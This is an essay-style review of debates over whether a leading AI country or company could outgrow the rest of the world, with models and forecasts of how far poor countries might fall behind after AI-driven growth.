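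Davidson sees two ways it could happen anyway. A small group might seize power and use obedient AI to run the government and the economy, which would let it block any sale. Or the United States and its allies might extend their controls on chip exports until authoritarian countries had no access to AGI, and China could lead a similar bloc if it were ahead. He thinks the second is probably more likely. Overall, he thinks the leading AI country likely could outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a concerted effort to stop copying, and he doesn't know whether it would.

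The essay leaves out war. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace objected that economic size does not let a country dominate a nuclear power. The American economy is 15 times as large as Russia's and 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, and the United States can't dictate to either. Davidson accepted that he had overlooked this, but replied that such a large economic lead would eventually bring the technology to disable a rival's nuclear weapons. That is possible, but it adds another speculative step to the argument.

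### Would AI researchers leak less than people?

Kokotajlo thought Davidson gave too much weight to copying. He had argued in 2019 that if progress became 10 to 100 times as fast, leaks and spying would not speed up to match, because people would still be doing them at a human pace. In the comments on Davidson's essay, he added that leaks should fall sharply once AIs do the research, because no human employee would know the important secrets and no human spy could join a team of AIs in a data centre. He also thought that a project could keep its AIs from leaking much more easily than an industry can keep its staff from talking.

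On this view, a head start of years would definitely be enough to outgrow the rest of the world, and a head start of months might be. Even a small country could do it if other countries didn't attack or blockade it.

Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology at home, as Kokotajlo mentions. It banned skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricted exports of machinery until 1843. These laws failed badly. Samuel Slater, a former apprentice in an English cotton mill, left in 1789 and helped to build similar machines in America from memory. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo says he thinks an AI company would do better because spies in the Industrial Revolution had a whole economy to steal from and decades to do it, while a company would need to guard its ideas for only a few years or months.

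His other example is the atomic bomb. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American project and still took four years longer to build one. If progress were ten times as fast and the theft took just as long, the four-year delay would equal 40 years of progress at the original pace.

Some of this seems right, but a company run by AIs would also keep most of what it knew in a few computer files. A thief who copied those files would get nearly everything at once, while Slater could carry away only one industry's methods in his head.

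Davidson replied that AI would speed up copying too. Someone who has a working product to study starts with more clues than its inventor had, so he saw no reason for AI to speed up inventing more than copying. He also expected new goods to reach other countries sooner. He agreed that spying would decline, but thought that spies and hackers account for only a small part of diffusion, and that companies reveal more by selling and publishing.

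In Nelson and Phelps's catch-up equation, a follower that does no research and closes 5% of the gap each year stays at 71% of the frontier's level of technology when the frontier grows at 2% a year. If the frontier's growth becomes 100 times as fast and copying doesn't speed up, the follower falls to about 2% of the frontier's level. If copying also becomes 100 times as fast, the follower stays at 71%.

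Davidson and Kokotajlo were making different assumptions about the leader's rivals. Davidson had assumed that other countries would have powerful AI too, either their own or rented from the leader. Kokotajlo was thinking of a leader with superintelligence and a rival with much weaker AI or none. He cited *AI 2027*, a scenario he helped to write. In it, when AI has sped up the leader's progress on algorithms 100-fold, a project six months behind still doesn't have AI as good as the best human researchers.

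Davidson conceded that in an explosion that fast, a six-month lead might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers who were also much cleverer and thought four times as fast. Copying could then be too slow to help. But he argued that software can't improve forever, and that once it stops improving, the follower will soon have AI about as good as the leader's. If factories and robots take many more years to spread, the follower will have time to catch up. Kokotajlo expected the growth in factories to overlap with the growth in software. By the time a rival made up the six months, he thought, the leader might own more than half of the relevant capital and might also have found a way to sabotage the rival.

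So the argument about leaks matters mainly if factories can multiply very quickly. If industry grows slowly, a leader could keep every secret for six months and still face well-equipped competitors for most of the build-up.

A small country could also lose its lead to a rival with more computing power. Kokotajlo began to give the example of Israel being six months ahead of the United States, which would have more than ten times as much computing power, but he withdrew it because he thought the United States would catch up quickly.

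### Making a temporary lead permanent

Even a very large lead would end if technology reached its limits, because the followers would eventually reach them too. Forethought discusses how a leader could prevent this by claiming resources that nobody owns yet. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's energy, so a country that controlled energy elsewhere in the solar system could dwarf any economy on Earth.

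Suppose a country has 90% of world output because its technology is years ahead. If it gains no new resources, its share falls again as other countries catch up. If it uses its lead to take 90% of the solar system's energy, it keeps that 90% even after everyone has the same technology.

This doesn't explain how it got to 90%. A country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of the new resources, particularly if the others realised what was at stake and hurried to claim their own. Davidson thinks it plausible that the first to arrive could take everything, but nobody has any real evidence about it.

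### Could one company do it?

Davidson also describes how a single company might outgrow the world. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, perhaps by automating AI research first and then buying most of the world's chips. It might also lobby for favourable regulation or sabotage its rivals. The monopoly would give it nearly all of the world's best intellectual labour for a few months or years.

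Then it would have to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital, such as factories, machines and buildings. Davidson estimates the total at about $400 trillion by multiplying world output of roughly $100 trillion by four. No company could buy half of that, so the company would have to build capital that could make more of itself.

He supposes the company gets $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months left before a rival catches up in AI. If the capital doubles every month, it grows to $512 trillion, which is more than everyone else has. But Davidson estimated that capital would take about a year to double soon after AGI. At that rate, the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months and would need more than eight and a half years to reach $400 trillion, even if nobody else built anything.

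A commenter pointed out that an initial doubling time of about 2.4 months, rather than one month, would be enough if production kept speeding up so that it became twice as fast after every three doublings.

Davidson later added a note that made the company's chances look better. He had used the doubling time just after AGI, but now thought the relevant one was the doubling time at the end of the software explosion, when AI would be far more capable and might design much faster-growing machines. In the comments he suggested a scenario with a six-month lead, $250 billion of capital, and robots that double in a month at first and then more quickly, though he said he would still bet against it. To pass $400 trillion in six months, the company would need nearly 11 doublings, or one every 17 days on average.

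The company has to overtake the rest of the world in factories before it loses its lead in AI, because improving machines takes practice as well as intelligence. If the rest of the world gets equally good AI while it still has more factories, it will build more machines, learn more from building them, and improve them faster than the company can. The company can manage with fewer factories only while its AI is much smarter and it can learn more from each machine it makes.

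The company would probably also need help from firms such as ASML. These firms could demand a large share of the profits, or wait a few months and work with the company's rival instead. Kokotajlo thought that a superintelligent AI would get around them, for example by hiring away their staff or outbidding them for their suppliers. Davidson replied that ASML had built its factories from many years of its suppliers' output, so even a very efficient newcomer would lose months, which the company can't spare.

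A company has one advantage over a country in that its managers can refuse any sale that would help a rival. But its home government would have strong reasons to stop it from growing that large, since so much industrial power could become military power. Davidson concluded that a company could plausibly outgrow the world but probably wouldn't.

### Poor countries ten years behind

Rich rivals are the most likely to keep up with a leader. For poorer countries, the most fully worked-out estimate is in *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), an essay from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) that also appeared on ChatGDP. It assumes that AI speeds up growth in the leading economies and that developing countries get the same boost ten years later.

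Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, sets out the mathematics. An economy consists of many tasks, and machines do a share *f* of them. With *K* machines, *L* workers and the productivity of each set to 1, output is:

Y = (K/f)^f × (L/(1−f))^(1−f)

While people still do some tasks, adding machines helps less and less, because there aren't enough workers for the work machines don't do. When *f* reaches 1, machines do every task, and the economy can grow as fast as they can build more machines. In the main scenario, *f* climbs along an S-shaped curve for 15 years, and growth rises from 2% to 18% a year.

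Developing countries go through the same transition ten years late, mostly because machines pay off later there. In Coefficient Giving's example, a robot that costs $50,000 a year to own and run saves money if it replaces a $65,000 worker in Seattle, but not if it replaces a $2,000 worker in Lilongwe, Malawi. Poor countries also pay higher interest rates and often lack reliable electricity, and more of their work is physical, which AI will probably automate later.

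The calculation compares two futures for the same developing countries, one with the delay and one without. At first, only the countries without the delay get any extra growth. The income gap widens until year 25, when both paths have the full boost of 16 percentage points. By then the delayed countries have missed the equivalent of ten years of that boost. Their incomes are lower by a factor of e^(0.16 × 10), or 4.95, which makes them about a fifth of what they would have been without the delay. They are still higher than they would have been without AI.

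The result is sensitive to the assumptions. The table uses Latham-Proença's formula.

| Scenario | Final growth rate | Gap caused by the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Main scenario | 18% | 5.0 |
| Delay of 5 years instead of 10 | 18% | 2.2 |
| Machines take over 75% of human tasks | 12.1% | 2.7 |
| Machines take over 50% of human tasks | 7.7% | 1.8 |

If machine costs halved every year instead of every three years, the delay would be 3.3 years and the gap only 1.7.

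The 18% comes from a numerical example by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which the economy invests 56% of its output. Even China's investment peaked at less than half of its output. Latham-Proença describes the 18% as a published benchmark rather than an estimate or a precise forecast.

Because growth settles at 18%, the gap stops widening at a factor of about 5. In Davidson's equation growth never settles, so the same ten-year delay would eventually become an unlimited lead. Coefficient Giving mentions this possibility and three others: the gap might stay at 5, close if the boost turned out to be temporary, or close because developing countries started growing faster than rich ones.

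### Objections to the ten-year delay

Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft, thought the model was too optimistic because many poor countries did not adopt earlier technologies after a fixed delay. In some places, electricity and computers still aren't in full use generations later. Most countries that caught up began by exporting manufactured goods made with low-wage labor, and AI might prevent others from doing the same by automating that work. Latham-Proença agreed that assuming a fixed delay was probably too optimistic, and said that a lower ceiling on automation in poor countries would widen the gap.

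Others might find the model too pessimistic, because AI could itself speed up adoption, for example by giving a Nigerian chemical plant the expertise of engineers it can't hire. Faster growth in rich countries would also increase demand for minerals and tourism. Latham-Proença thinks these effects are real but too weak to cancel the barriers to adoption. This is a judgement rather than a result of the model, which leaves out trade.

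If robots turn out to be much harder to build than clever software, the argument largely fails, as Latham-Proença accepts. Poor countries could then specialise in physical work and sell the results to rich ones.

### Official forecasts

International organisations also expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries, but by far less. IMF economists estimated in 2025 that AI could raise growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income countries, and that better preparation in poorer countries would probably not remove the whole difference. In the World Trade Organization's 2025 report, if the poorest countries don't catch up in technology, incomes rise by about 14% in rich countries and 8% in the poorest by 2040, which increases the ratio between them by about 6%. If poorer countries halve the gap in digital infrastructure and use AI more widely, incomes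 in the poorest rise by about 15%. The United Nations Development Programme gave a similar warning in its December 2025 report, *The Next Great Divergence*.

The IMF has also found that people in poor countries use language models less, judging by activity on Windows computers. Coefficient Giving cites an IMF estimate that sub-Saharan Africa's output would gain about 4% over ten years even with high adoption.

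None of these forecasts assumes that machines take over nearly all work, so they aren't really evidence against a fivefold gap. Even in a scenario of rapid AI progress, the AI experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected growth of only about 5% a year in 2050. The official figures seem a better guide to AI that helps people do their jobs, while the larger figures apply only if AI replaces workers.

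Some income gaps were already widening before AI could have affected them much. According to World Bank figures that Latham-Proença quotes, income per head grew by about 1.9% a year in the United States between 2016 and 2024, and fell by 0.3% a year in sub-Saharan Africa.
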